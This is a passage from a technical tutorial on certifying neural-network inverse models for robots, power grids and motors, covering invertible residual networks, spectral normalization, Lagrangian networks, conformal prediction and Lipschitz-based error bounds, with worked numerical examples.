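*Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network solves an inverse problem without error. The unknown is a vector with a fixed number of non-zero entries, each between a small positive number and 1. The forward model multiplies this vector by a known matrix and returns fewer measurements than the vector has entries. The network only has to identify which entries are non-zero, because solving linear equations then gives their values.

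The proof therefore only has to show that each output is positive if its entry is non-zero and negative if it is zero. A vector with 50 entries, three of them non-zero, has 19,600 possible patterns of non-zero entries, and checking each separately would be slow. However, linear bound propagation needs only the minimum of a linear function over the whole set of possible inputs. Bunel and colleagues find it by calculating the lowest contribution each entry could make and adding up the smallest ones. For the function −x₁ − 2x₂ − 3x₃ − 4x₄ with two non-zero entries, the minimum is −7. A verifier that ignored the limit on non-zero entries would use −10.

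They verified networks for vectors with up to 50 entries, including cases where some measurements indicate only whether a value exceeds a threshold. This problem is simpler than the fuel gauge problem because the forward model is linear apart from those thresholds and the measurements have no noise.

Electricity grids provide larger examples. The power flow equations determine how much power enters or leaves each bus (a junction in the grid), given the voltage at every bus. Operators often need to do the reverse and find voltages or generator settings that will meet a given demand, preferably at the lowest cost. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu et al., 2020) computed worst-case errors for neural networks that do this, and they were up to ten times larger than the worst errors found by conventional methods. The worst cases were at the edges of the training domain. Training on a larger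 domain than the one to be verified reduced these errors, and might also help the fuel gauge in its bad corner.

Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, compared networks directly with the power flow equations. Their networks are forward models that predict power flows from voltages, but the calculation involves the same combination of ReLUs and products of variables. They replaced the exact problem with a semidefinite program, a convex relaxation that is easier to solve, and tightened it step by step. Their networks had 25 to 100 ReLUs and covered grids of 14 to 200 buses. On average, the bounds on active power errors for the largest grid took 38 minutes to compute and were 949 times tighter than those a standard solver found in the same time. For reactive power on the 118-bus grid, the standard solver gave slightly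 tighter bounds on average. These comparisons do not show whether any of the networks is accurate enough to use.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, study a true inverse network, which predicts the voltage at every bus from the demand. They verified operational limits on voltages, currents and generator output for grids of 57 to 793 buses. They made verification easier by describing each voltage by its real and imaginary parts instead of its magnitude and angle, which removes sines and cosines from the equations. Verification is also easier because the current in a line depends only on the voltages at its two ends, so the verifier can ignore the network's other outputs when it checks that line.

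Applying the power flow equations to the predicted voltages gives the demand that those voltages would serve. The difference from the original demand is the round-trip error. A generator can make up the difference at its own bus, but nothing can at a bus with only consumers, and some of them might lose power. Giraud and colleagues accept a total imbalance of up to 1%. Because 10 MW too much at one bus cancels 10 MW too little at another in the total, they also report the average absolute error per bus. Errors can't cancel in that average, but a low average can still include a large error at one bus.

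## Build the property into the network

In every proof so far, the engineer trains a network first and then checks whether it has the required property. For some properties, the engineer can instead choose a structure that guarantees the property whatever the network's weights. For example, a torque network can output 12·tanh(z), where z is the number its last layer computes. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the torque always stays between −12 and 12 N·m, so this limit needs no separate check.

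A penalty in the training loss only pulls the weights towards the permitted ones, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Guaranteeing the property requires a formula that converts any numbers into permitted weights. One such formula takes any square matrix θ and computes the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ). Multiplying two inputs by this matrix never changes the distance between them. If θ is 2×2, the matrix exponential is a rotation by θ₁₂ − θ₂₁ radians, so the layer remains a rotation however training changes θ.

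### Invertible residual networks

Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, start from a common building block that adds a correction to its input:

F(u) = u + c·G(u).

G is a small network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so two outputs are never farther apart than their inputs, and c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The engineer trains F as a forward model, for example from torque to acceleration, and uses its inverse as the inverse model.

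Two different inputs cannot share an output. If u and u′ had the same output, then u − u′ would equal −c(G(u) − G(u′)), which is at most c times as long as u − u′. Since c < 1, this is possible only if u = u′.

To find the input for a wanted output y, rewrite the equation as u = y − c·G(u), start with u₀ = y, and repeat

uₖ₊₁ = y − c·G(uₖ).

If u* is the solution, then uₖ₊₁ − u* = −c(G(uₖ) − G(u*)), so each step multiplies the error by at most c. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, this contraction also guarantees that a solution exists for every y.

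Let G be the sine function, c = 0.5 and y = 0.3. The iteration gives 0.3, 0.152, 0.224, 0.189 and 0.206. The solution is 0.2004, so the errors are 0.100, 0.048, 0.024, 0.012 and 0.006. The engineer can bound the error without knowing the solution, because the error after n steps is at most cⁿ/(1 − c) times the length of the first step. In the example, this bound is 0.018 after four steps.

Reducing the error a millionfold takes at most 20 steps at c = 0.5 and 132 at c = 0.9. In tests on images, Behrmann and colleagues found the errors imperceptible after 5 to 20 steps. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025), which applies these networks to inverse problems, reports that 10 to 20 steps usually suffice. If a network has several blocks, the program inverts them from last to first.

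### How steep the inverse can be

An inverse can exist and still be too sensitive to use. For one block,

‖F(u) − F(u′)‖ ≥ ‖u − u′‖ − c‖G(u) − G(u′)‖ ≥ (1 − c)‖u − u′‖,

so its inverse stretches distances by at most 1/(1 − c). That is a factor of 2 at c = 0.5 and 10 at c = 0.9. The factors multiply from block to block, so for six blocks the limit is 2⁶ = 64 at c = 0.5 and a million at c = 0.9. A change of 0.001 rad/s² in the wanted acceleration could then change the torque by up to 0.064 N·m in the first case and 1,000 N·m in the second. Rounding alone could matter at c = 0.9. A 32-bit number near 1 can be off by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which the inverse could turn into 0.06.

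These are upper limits, and *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (2020) notes that bounds multiplied over layers are often loose. In *Certified Feedforward Tracking for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Invertible Neural Networks* (2026), Altiner, Sarkar and colleagues estimated a factor of only 3.28 near one reference motion for a six-block network in a motor controller, but this is not a proven bound. The problem does occur in practice, which is one reason Cui and colleagues test ordinary networks for invertibility instead.

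Lowering c makes the inverse less steep but limits the functions the network can represent. With one input, each block has a slope between 1 − c and 1 + c, so six blocks at c = 0.5 have a slope of at most 1.5⁶ = 11.4. A one-joint arm with an inertia of 0.05 kg·m² needs a slope of 20, so the engineer must rescale the units, raise c or add blocks. A chain of blocks also cannot produce a mirror image, such as F(u) = −u for a single joint, unless the engineer adds a fixed sign change. The network must also have as many outputs as inputs, which suits torques and accelerations but not a fuel gauge with four unknowns and twelve readings.

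Behrmann and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on two image-classification tests, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They limited each of the three layers in a block separately, so the block's own constant is at most the cube of the limit. The middle columns follow from that:

| Limit per layer | Block's constant | Block's inverse | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 6.69% | 23.97% |
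| 0.9 | 0.73 | 3.7 | 6.78% | 24.58% |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 1.5 | 6.93% | 25.99% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.14 | 8.71% | 29.45% |

The mildest limit barely reduces accuracy, but over the 54 blocks in these networks, the limit on the inverse is more than 10³⁰ in the 0.9 row and about 1,400 in the 0.5 row. The setting that preserves accuracy therefore guarantees almost nothing about sensitivity to noise. An inverse model for a robot would need far fewer blocks, but it also has to return accurate numbers rather than just the right class, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

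### Spectral normalization

All of this requires G's Lipschitz constant to be at most 1. A matrix stretches distances by at most its largest singular value, and a ReLU never stretches them, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' largest singular values. During training, spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value.

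Power iteration, the usual way to estimate the largest singular value, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. Its estimates approach the true value from below. For the matrix [2, 0; 0, 1], whose largest singular value is 2, starting from the vector (1, 3) gives 1.14, then 1.71, then 1.97. If training stops at the first estimate, the normalized matrix still stretches some distances by 1.75. At c = 0.9, the block's constant could then be 1.58, so the proof of invertibility fails.

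Behrmann and colleagues therefore calculated the singular values exactly after training. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which works on the whole matrix instead of a vector and approaches the true value from above. For the same matrix, it gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001, all of which are safe to divide by.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can also be much larger than the network's own constant. For example, the absolute value |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but each of the two weight matrices used to compute it has a largest singular value of √2, so the product is 2. A network normalized to a product of 1 can compute only |z|/2 this way. Calculating the exact constant is NP-hard, according to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), so designers still rely on products.

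Other structures put fewer limits on what the network can approximate. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks with residual connections and a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with that constant. Whether this holds for several outputs, which an arm with several joints needs, is an open question. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks of this kind with one to two billion parameters, so size is no longer the obstacle for image classifiers.

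### Landing a drone

An early use of spectral normalization in control was landing a quadrotor. Near the ground, air from the rotors exerts an extra force on the drone that simple formulas predict poorly. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network on about six minutes of manual flight to predict this force.

The force and the right rotor command depend on each other, so the controller computes each new command from the force predicted for the previous one. The same iteration inverts a residual block. While the drone's state stays fixed, the commands converge to a single solution if the network's Lipschitz constant times the largest factor by which the controller converts forces into commands is below 1.

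In take-off and landing tests, the learned model reduced the height error from 0.13 m to zero. On a path that passed close over the edge of a table, it reduced that error from 0.153 m to 0.027 m. Without spectral normalization, the controller could produce unexpected commands that led to a crash.

Normalization limits how quickly the predicted force can change, but it does not limit the error in that force. In their stability proof, Shi and colleagues assume that this error has a finite bound, which they do not calculate, and that commands change little from one step to the next.

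### Networks with chosen slopes

With residual blocks, the engineer sets c and has to accept whatever limits the product gives. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, let the engineer choose both limits for the whole network:

μ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ ν‖x − x′‖.

These limits are like m and L in the comparison of recovery and round-trip error, but the learned model satisfies them by construction. Its inverse therefore stretches distances by at most 1/μ. The network, BiLipNet, alternates rotation-like layers with blocks of the form μx + H(x). A single matrix condition covers all the layers in a block, which gives much tighter limits than multiplying the layers' separate norms. A formula generates weights that always satisfy this condition.

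Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on image classifiers with the same certified limits. With a ratio ν/μ of 18.6, BiLipNet classified 84.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the spectrally normalized network classified 62.7% correctly. Even with a ratio of 2.3 million, the spectrally normalized network reached only 76.7%. BiLipNet needs about 1.5 times as many parameters, and computing its inverse still requires an iterative solver, which converges more slowly when ν/μ is large.

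The engineer has to choose limits that the plant satisfies. Otherwise the limits force an error in the model, just as too small a sensitivity bound K does. With μ = 0.2, a forward model of the two-link arm's hand distance must be wrong by at least 6 mm somewhere between elbow angles of 10° and 20°, however long it trains.

Torque determines acceleration only once the arm's angles and velocities are known. Wang and colleagues handle this with a "partially bi-Lipschitz" network, whose limits apply to one group of inputs while the others stay fixed. For the two-link arm with 1 kg at the elbow and 1 kg at the hand, the slope from torque to acceleration lies between 0.17 and 5.83 at every elbow angle, so μ and ν should cover that range. *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (2026) uses BiLipNet for robot motion planning, with μ and ν as trainable parameters, and μ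 also appears in a bound on the planned velocity.

### An exact inverse of an inexact model

None of these designs makes the learned model match the plant. Let f be the plant, F the learned forward model, and u the command that F's exact inverse returns for the target y. Since F(u) = y, the round-trip error is

‖f(u) − y‖ = ‖f(u) − F(u)‖.

All of the forward model's error at u therefore appears in the result. Suppose the network describes the one-joint arm perfectly until someone adds the extra 0.2 kg from the earlier example. The exact inverse then supplies 1.96 N·m too little to hold the rod horizontal, and the arm accelerates downward at 1.6 rad/s².

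For measurement, the model's error can grow further. The recovery error is at most ‖f(x) − F(x)‖/μ, so with six residual blocks at c = 0.5, a forward error of 0.01 could lead to an error as large as 0.64 in the estimated cause.

The equation for the round-trip error also makes verification easier, because the verifier doesn't have to analyze the inversion. The engineer can use the methods described earlier to prove that F is within some distance e of the plant model for every command in a box. The round-trip error is then at most e for every target that the inverse of F maps to a command in that box. If the iteration stops early, the round-trip error grows by at most the remaining command error times the plant's Lipschitz constant.

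### Inertia that stays positive

For inverse dynamics, the engineer can build in some of the mechanics. Lutter, Ritter and Peters (2019), in *Deep Lagrangian Networks*, train a network that takes the joint angles q and returns a lower-triangular matrix L and the gravity torques. The inertia matrix is then M = LLᵀ. Its diagonal is positive because the network passes those entries through a function that is never negative and adds a small constant b. For any nonzero joint velocity v,

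vᵀMv = vᵀLLᵀv = ‖Lᵀv‖² > 0,

because a triangular matrix with a positive diagonal is invertible. The kinetic energy is therefore positive for every choice of weights. The engineer no longer has to ask a verifier to bound M₁₁M₂₂ − M₁₂².

The Euler–Lagrange equation gives the remaining torques from derivatives of M. The network never receives velocities or accelerations, which enter only through that equation. If the arm moves twice as fast, the torques due to its motion become four times as large, even if the training data contain no such speeds. Solving the same equation for acceleration gives a forward model that is exactly consistent with the inverse one, with no iteration. On a simulated two-joint robot and a real seven-joint arm, Lutter and colleagues found that the method learned faster than earlier ones and extrapolated better to new motions.

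The original network learns the gravity torques directly, so nothing prevents the model from gaining energy when the arm moves slowly around a closed loop. *Combining Physics and Deep Learning to learn Continuous-Time Dynamics Models* (2021) describes a version that learns the potential energy instead and differentiates it to get the torques, which rules out this energy gain.

A positive inertia can still be far too small. If L = [0.1, 0; 1, 0.1], the smallest eigenvalue of M is about 0.0001, a hundredth of b² = 0.01. The forward model could then turn a torque error of 0.1 N·m into an acceleration error of about 1,000 rad/s². *Deep Lagrangian Networks for end-to-end learning of energy-based control for under-actuated systems* (2019), a later version, keeps every eigenvalue at or above a chosen constant ε. Adding ε to the diagonal of M itself, as *L-Learning* (2026) does with its own constant,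 is enough to guarantee this bound.

Positive definiteness also does not guarantee that an inertia is physically possible. A rigid body's moments of inertia about its three principal axes are the integrals of y² + z², x² + z² and x² + y² over its mass. The first two add up to the third plus twice the integral of z², so no moment can exceed the sum of the other two. Moments of 1, 1 and 3 kg·m² are all positive, but no rigid body can have them. *Encoding Physical Constraints in Differentiable Newton-Euler Algorithm* (2020) points out that Deep Lagrangian Networks do not enforce this rule.

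*Floating-Base Deep Lagrangian Networks* (Schulze, Negri and colleagues, 2025) builds the rule into a network for walking robots. The network learns how the mass is spread along each axis and calculates the moments of inertia from that, so the rule holds automatically. It also keeps the total mass constant and makes the inertia of each leg's joints independent of the angles of the other legs. On data from several simulated and real four-legged and humanoid robots, the model performed better overall than the alternatives they tested.

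This kind of structure does not necessarily reduce accuracy. In the industrial-robot test mentioned earlier, a dissipative Lagrangian network was slightly more accurate than a plain one. But none of these designs bounds the torque error, and they make such a bound harder to prove because M contains products and the other torques contain derivatives.

### Torque and joint limits

The 12·tanh(z) layer from the start of this section holds for every input, including readings from a broken sensor. One drawback is that tanh flattens near the limit. At 11.9 N·m its slope is a sixtieth of its slope at zero, so training corrects errors there slowly. The alternative is to cut the output off sharply, which takes two ReLUs:

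torque = −12 + ReLU(z + 12) − ReLU(z − 12).

A verifier for ReLU networks can handle this layer exactly, but a training example beyond the limit produces no gradient, so the network learns nothing from it.

Neither layer enables the arm to perform a motion that needs more torque than the limit allows. The motion in the earlier example needs 14.81 N·m, so a 12 N·m limit leaves the torque 2.81 N·m too low, however well the network has learned. The arm then accelerates at 2.19 rad/s² instead of 5 rad/s².

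Limits that involve several joints need a different layer. If two motors share a power supply that allows |τ₁| + |τ₂| ≤ 15 N·m, the layer can multiply both torques by 15/(|τ₁| + |τ₂|) whenever the sum is too large. The scaled torques always satisfy the limit, but the layer reduces both even if only one was excessive.

For inverse kinematics, the same approach keeps the commanded joint angles off their stops. An elbow output of 90° + 80°·tanh(z) always lies between 10° and 170°, which also excludes the two-link arm's singular positions. For inverse dynamics, an output layer alone can't keep the joint off its stops, because the network commands a torque and the angle follows from the motion. If the one-joint arm is moving at 2 rad/s and is 0.05 rad from a stop, it must brake at 40 rad/s² to avoid hitting it. A 12 N·m motor can brake it at only about 22 rad/s², even with gravity and friction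 helping, so the controller has to start braking earlier.

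## Bound the error from data when the plant is unknown

The proofs so far all depend on a trusted forward model. For a motor with complicated friction, there may be no such model, only recordings of inputs and outputs. One option is to train a second network on the recordings and treat it as the plant. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) does this for robots that push objects, where no usable equations exist. The proof is rigorous for the learned model, but it applies to the real robot only if the learned model's errors stay within the limits the engineer assumed.

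Recordings can bound the error at an untried input only with an assumption that connects that input to the recorded ones. The assumption can be about how future inputs arise, as in conformal prediction, or about how sharply the plant's behaviour can change between recordings.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns errors on held-out data into a limit that the next error will probably respect. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. The engineer trains the network on one part of the data, calculates its error on each of n calibration examples from the rest, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a failure probability of α, the limit is the error at position

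k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Suppose the engineer tests a torque network on 19 new motions of the one-joint arm, and the three largest errors are 0.31, 0.38 and 0.52 N·m. For α = 0.1, k is 18, so the limit is the 18th smallest error, 0.38 N·m. The error on the next motion has at least a 90% probability of being within this limit.

If the next motion comes from the same source as the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20. It exceeds 0.38 only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20. The exact condition is that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. No other assumption about the network or the plant is needed, although a poor network will have a large limit.

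The number of examples needed depends on α, because the rule gives no limit when k exceeds n. A failure probability of 1% needs at least 99 examples, and one of 10⁻⁹ needs almost a billion. As with random sampling for the fuel gauge, the number of inputs does not affect how many examples are needed.

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new motions, and an unlucky set may contain mostly easy motions, which makes the limit too low. With 19 examples, the limit has about an 8% chance of covering fewer than 80% of future motions. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter rule, based on the binomial distribution, that also bounds the chance of covering too few motions. For example, a limit set at the largest of 29 errors covers at least 90% of future motions with 95% confidence, because 0.9²⁹ is less than 0.05. Zakrzewski's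 sample sizes for the fuel gauge come from the same calculation.

### A tracking bound for a motor

Altiner and colleagues combine conformal prediction with an invertible residual network to control a motor whose equations are unknown. Their feedforward controller calculates the whole input in advance from the desired motion and makes no corrections during the motion. The motion repeats, so once the motor has settled, its input and output consist of sinusoids at a few fixed frequencies. Eleven numbers describe each signal: a constant and two for each of the frequencies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 Hz. The plant f therefore maps eleven numbers to eleven numbers, and the network F learns that map.

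Let y be the wanted output, u = F⁻¹(y) the input that the network returns, and u* the ideal input, for which f(u*) = y. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the plant and L′ that of the inverse network. Then

‖f(u) − y‖ = ‖f(u) − f(u*)‖

≤ L‖u − u*‖

= L‖F⁻¹(y) − F⁻¹(F(u*))‖

≤ L·L′‖y − F(u*)‖

= L·L′‖f(u*) − F(u*)‖.

The tracking error is therefore at most L·L′ times the network's error at the ideal input.

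The earlier equation for the round-trip error, ‖f(u) − y‖ = ‖f(u) − F(u)‖, needs no constants, but the longer route has a statistical advantage. Each calibration example pairs an input with the output it produced, and (u*, y) is a pair of the same kind. If the wanted motion is a random draw from the same source, the error at u* ranks like the calibration errors, and their limit q applies to it. That limit need not hold at u, because the network produces u and it may not resemble the recorded inputs. The longer route therefore bounds the tracking error by L·L′·q with a probability of at least 1 − α.

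Altiner and colleagues tested this on a simulated motor that turns a load against nonlinear friction. They generated 1.28 million data points from inputs that combined three frequencies with random amplitudes and phases, and set aside 15% of the points for calibration. The network's root-mean-square error was 0.09°. At α = 0.1, the conformal limit q was 0.446°. They estimated L and L′ near the desired motion, a sine wave of 15° at 1 Hz, and got 1.52 and 3.28.

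Multiplying the three numbers gives 2.22° for the combined size of the frequency components. Multiplying that by √6 gives a limit of about 5.4° on the error at any moment. The largest error in the simulation was 0.495°, so the bound held but was 11 times the actual maximum.

Most of the actual error came from outside the network. Friction produces harmonics at 7 Hz and above, and an input with nothing above 5 Hz cannot cancel them. Altiner and colleagues calculate that this 5 Hz limit alone causes an error of 0.462°. The theorem covers only the output's components up to 5 Hz, so a plant with stronger high harmonics could exceed the converted bound even if every assumption held.

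The same data would support a tighter bound. The engineer can run each recorded output yᵢ through the inverse network and use the recovery error ‖F⁻¹(yᵢ) − uᵢ‖ as the score. The conformal limit on this score bounds ‖u − u*‖ directly, so the bound doesn't need L′. If the motor is available for more tests, the engineer can run the finished controller on randomly drawn motions and measure the tracking error. Nineteen such runs give a 90% guarantee without either constant, and they include the high harmonics.

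### Random draws and chosen motions

The theorem requires the reference motion to be drawn at random, but an operator normally chooses it. The error bound can then fail even when the motion and its ideal input lie within the range of the data, the condition under which Altiner and colleagues regard the requirement as mild. Suppose that 5% of the calibration motions are very slow, and that friction always makes the network's error on them larger than q. The 90% guarantee is still correct, since it allows 10% of random draws to fail, but if an operator runs only slow motions, the error will exceed q every time.

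Random inputs would almost never produce the test motion, a pure 1 Hz sine wave, because the input must contain 3 and 5 Hz components in exactly the proportions that cancel the friction's harmonics. The bound held for this motion and for others of different amplitudes, which is useful evidence, but the theorem does not imply that it would.

More careful statistics can't fully fix this. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no useful method can guarantee a given success rate at each input without further assumptions about the distribution. Calibrating separately for groups of motions, such as slow and fast ones, partly helps. The guarantee then holds on average within each group, but each group needs its own examples. If the operator uses only a few motions, it is simpler to run each one on the plant and measure the error.

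Altiner and colleagues assume that the plant's Lipschitz constant is known. They mention a way to estimate it from data, which would add another failure probability, but they leave out that analysis. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that data can give a lower confidence bound on the constant but not an upper bound, because the constant is the steepest slope anywhere and the steepest place may lie between samples.

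The simulated motor's friction shows how far off an estimate can be. Its largest nonlinear term is 0.04·tanh(15v), where v is the speed in rad/s, and its slope is 0.6 at v = 0. If every sample had a speed of at least 0.2 rad/s in either direction, the slope between any two of them would be at most 0.2. The estimate would be a third of the true value, and so would any error bound proportional to it.

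### When conditions change

The calibration data must also come from the conditions in which the plant will operate. If the one-joint arm picks up the extra 0.2 kg from the earlier example, its torque error near the horizontal can rise by 1.96 N·m, about five times the 0.38 N·m limit from the 19 motions. Simulated calibration data carry a similar risk. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) proposes fitting a model to recorded data and simulating the controller on that model to generate errors. The guarantee then assumes that simulated and real errors are exchangeable.

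Changing the controller can also void the guarantee, because a new controller takes the plant through different states. This problem arises when an engineer calibrates a bound, uses it to adjust the controller's safety margins, and then continues to rely on the old bound. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* addresses it by comparing each future error with the error under the updated margins in otherwise identical conditions. If the update can raise an error by at most a known amount, adding that amount to the bound preserves the guarantee.

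Another approach measures how much the distribution of motions has changed. If no motion is more than β times as likely in operation as in calibration, the failure probability rises from α to at most βα. With α = 0.01 and β = 5, it is at most 5%. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), such ratios are very hard to estimate with many variables, and errors in the estimate invalidate the guarantee. Its method therefore treats β as a setting and limits how far a new controller may depart from the old one. The bound does not help an operator who repeats a single motion, because no finite β covers that case.

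*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) gives more weight to calibration examples near the planned state and command. An example at distance d has weight ρ^d, where ρ is at most 1. The new point has weight 1, and the method treats its error as infinite. The 90% limit on the error is therefore infinite when the new point has more than 10% of the total weight, which happens when there is too little nearby data. For example, if ρ = 0.5 and there are 100 examples, all at distance 5, each has a weight of 0.031. Together they weigh 3.1, so the new point has 24% of the total and the limit is infinite.

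When the limit is finite, it holds with probability at least 1 − α minus a term for the remaining shift. That term is a weighted sum of total variation distances, which measure how much the joint distribution of the errors changes when the new error is swapped with a calibration error. The engineer can't calculate the final probability because these distances are unknown for an unknown plant. The allowed failure probabilities also add up over a plan, so at α = 0.01 per step, a 20-step plan has a guarantee of at most 80% before the subtraction for shift. In simulations of a car with four state variables and a quadcopter with twelve, the method was nonetheless safer than planners with a fixed error bound or none, especially outside the region of the training data.

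### Bounds from an assumed slope

Zakrzewski's grid argument also works with measurements in place of a simulation. If the plant's slope never exceeds K and the network's never exceeds γ, then within a distance r of a recorded input where the error is e, the error is at most

e + (K + γ)·r.

The bound holds for every input in the domain, including any an operator chooses. If the measurements contain errors, the size of the largest error must be added to the bound.

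Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024), in *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks*, applied this to the accelerations that friction causes in a simulated two-link arm. They used 120,000 data points and a network whose structure limits its slope to 2.55. The error bound was 0.83 rad/s², compared with an average of 4.11 rad/s² for ordinary networks. Friction is zero when the arm is still, neither joint moved faster than 0.1 rad/s, and they estimated K as 0.59. On these figures, the acceleration from friction never exceeds about 0.08 rad/s², so a model that always returned zero would have an error bound about a tenth as large as the network's.

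*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) replaces the pessimistic sum K + γ with the slope of the difference between plant and network, which is small when the two curves have similar shapes. In the paper's one-variable example, this slope is at most 0.192, every point is within 0.363 of a training point, and the largest training error is 0.116, so the error bound is 0.192 × 0.363 + 0.116 = 0.186.

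They have to estimate that slope from data. They draw many batches of random pairs of points, record the steepest slope in each batch, and fit a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima. Their estimate is that upper end plus a safety margin. Its stated confidence is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches, so the estimate can still miss steeper slopes between samples.

The other obstacle is the number of samples needed. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) notes that the largest gap between n samples typically shrinks only as n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. Halving the gap therefore takes 8 times as many samples for the one-joint arm, whose inverse model has three inputs, and 262,144 times as many for a six-joint arm with 18 inputs. Knuth and colleagues used nine million samples for a six-variable quadrotor near hover.

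The experiment on a simulated seven-joint arm needed only 2,475 training samples, plus 275 to estimate the slope, because it restricted the domain to small balls around the training data and made the planner stay inside them. The error bound was 0.111, and the largest tracking error in 25 runs was 0.038.

### Gaussian processes

Gaussian process regression predicts an unknown function from samples and gives a variance with each prediction, which grows with distance from the data. A kernel, a formula for how similar two inputs are, determines how smooth the predictions are. Giacomuzzo, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Controller based on Gaussian Processes for Robotic Manipulators*, use it for inverse dynamics. They keep the textbook torque equation and learn only the difference between its torques and the measured ones. For each joint, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the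 error of the prediction is at most

√β × (the prediction's standard deviation)

at every point of a closed and bounded set at once. The factor is

β = 2B² + 300·I·ln³((n + 1)/δ),

where n is the number of samples, I measures how much the samples could reveal about the function, and B is the function's norm for the chosen kernel. This norm, called the RKHS norm, is larger for functions that vary more sharply.

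The bound holds for all points in the set at once, so the operator can choose any motion within the set. But the bound can be very loose. With 1,000 samples and δ = 0.01, even I = 1 makes the second term about 458,000, so the bound is at least 677 standard deviations. The formula also assumes bounded measurement noise, although the regression assumes Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) criticizes earlier bounds for excluding Gaussian noise and for needing quantities such as I that nobody can compute efficiently.

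Newer bounds are tighter, but many still require B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that engineers cannot currently derive a limit on this norm from the knowledge they usually have, and that an invalid limit led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments. Data give only a lower bound on B, as they do with slopes, because the norm of the smoothest function through noise-free samples is never larger than B. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) estimates B from how quickly the approximation improves as samples accumulate, but it needs noise-free samples, which a torque sensor can't provide.

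*Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (Jang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a kernel method to learn the inverse model itself. The controller picks each reference target from outputs already in its data. An engineer can check from the data set whether the controller will bring the output close to zero and keep it there. The check assumes noise-free data, known Lipschitz constants for both the plant and its inverse, and a known limit on the inverse's norm.

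### Choosing what to assume

| Method | Assumption | Statement | Sample cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | New and calibration cases are exchangeable | The error stays within q with probability 1 − α, averaged over draws | At least 1/α − 1, for any number of inputs |
| Tracking bound of Altiner and colleagues | The same, plus known Lipschitz constants for the plant and the inverse network | The tracking error stays within L·L′·q with probability 1 − α, averaged over draws | The same |
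| Weighted conformal prediction | The shift between calibration and use is small | As for split conformal prediction, with a lower probability | Higher, because distant examples count for less |
| Samples and a slope limit | Known Lipschitz constants and bounded measurement error | The error stays within the bound at every input in the domain | Exponential in the number of inputs |
| Gaussian process | Known limit on the function's norm, and limited noise | With probability 1 − δ, the bound holds at every input in the set | Enough to make the variance small throughout the set |

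An engineer who knows part of the physics can take far fewer measurements by applying the slope method only to the unknown part. Suppose the one-joint arm's inertia and gravity torque are known, leaving only friction, and friction depends only on velocity, between −2 and 2 rad/s. About 400 measurements then cover the range at intervals of 0.01 rad/s. Covering angle, velocity and acceleration with 400 values each would take 64 million. The smaller number is enough only if friction depends on velocity alone, which the engineer can test by repeating some of the measurements at other angles and loads.

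## Turn an error bound into a tracking guarantee

With a controller that measures and corrects an arm's deviation from its planned path, a bound on the torque error also bounds that deviation. Without such feedback, a constant error of 0.5 N·m would move the one-joint arm about 0.25 rad (14°) from a horizontal position within a second, and the deviation would keep growing. Altiner and colleagues could do without feedback because their motor's load springs back towards its centre.

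### Computed-torque control

Computed-torque control uses the inverse model to cancel the arm's dynamics and a feedback term to correct what remains. Let e be the actual angle minus the planned angle, ė the velocity error and ë the acceleration error. The controller first calculates

commanded acceleration = planned acceleration − 20·ė − 100·e.

The numbers 100 and 20 are the feedback gains. The inverse model converts the measured angle, the measured velocity and this commanded acceleration into a torque. *Robust Tuning of Robot Control Systems* (Minis and Uebel, 1992) describes the method for conventional models, and *Physics-Aware Sparse Learning and Selective Online Adaptation for Euler-Lagrange Robot Dynamics* (2026) uses the same control law with a learned model.

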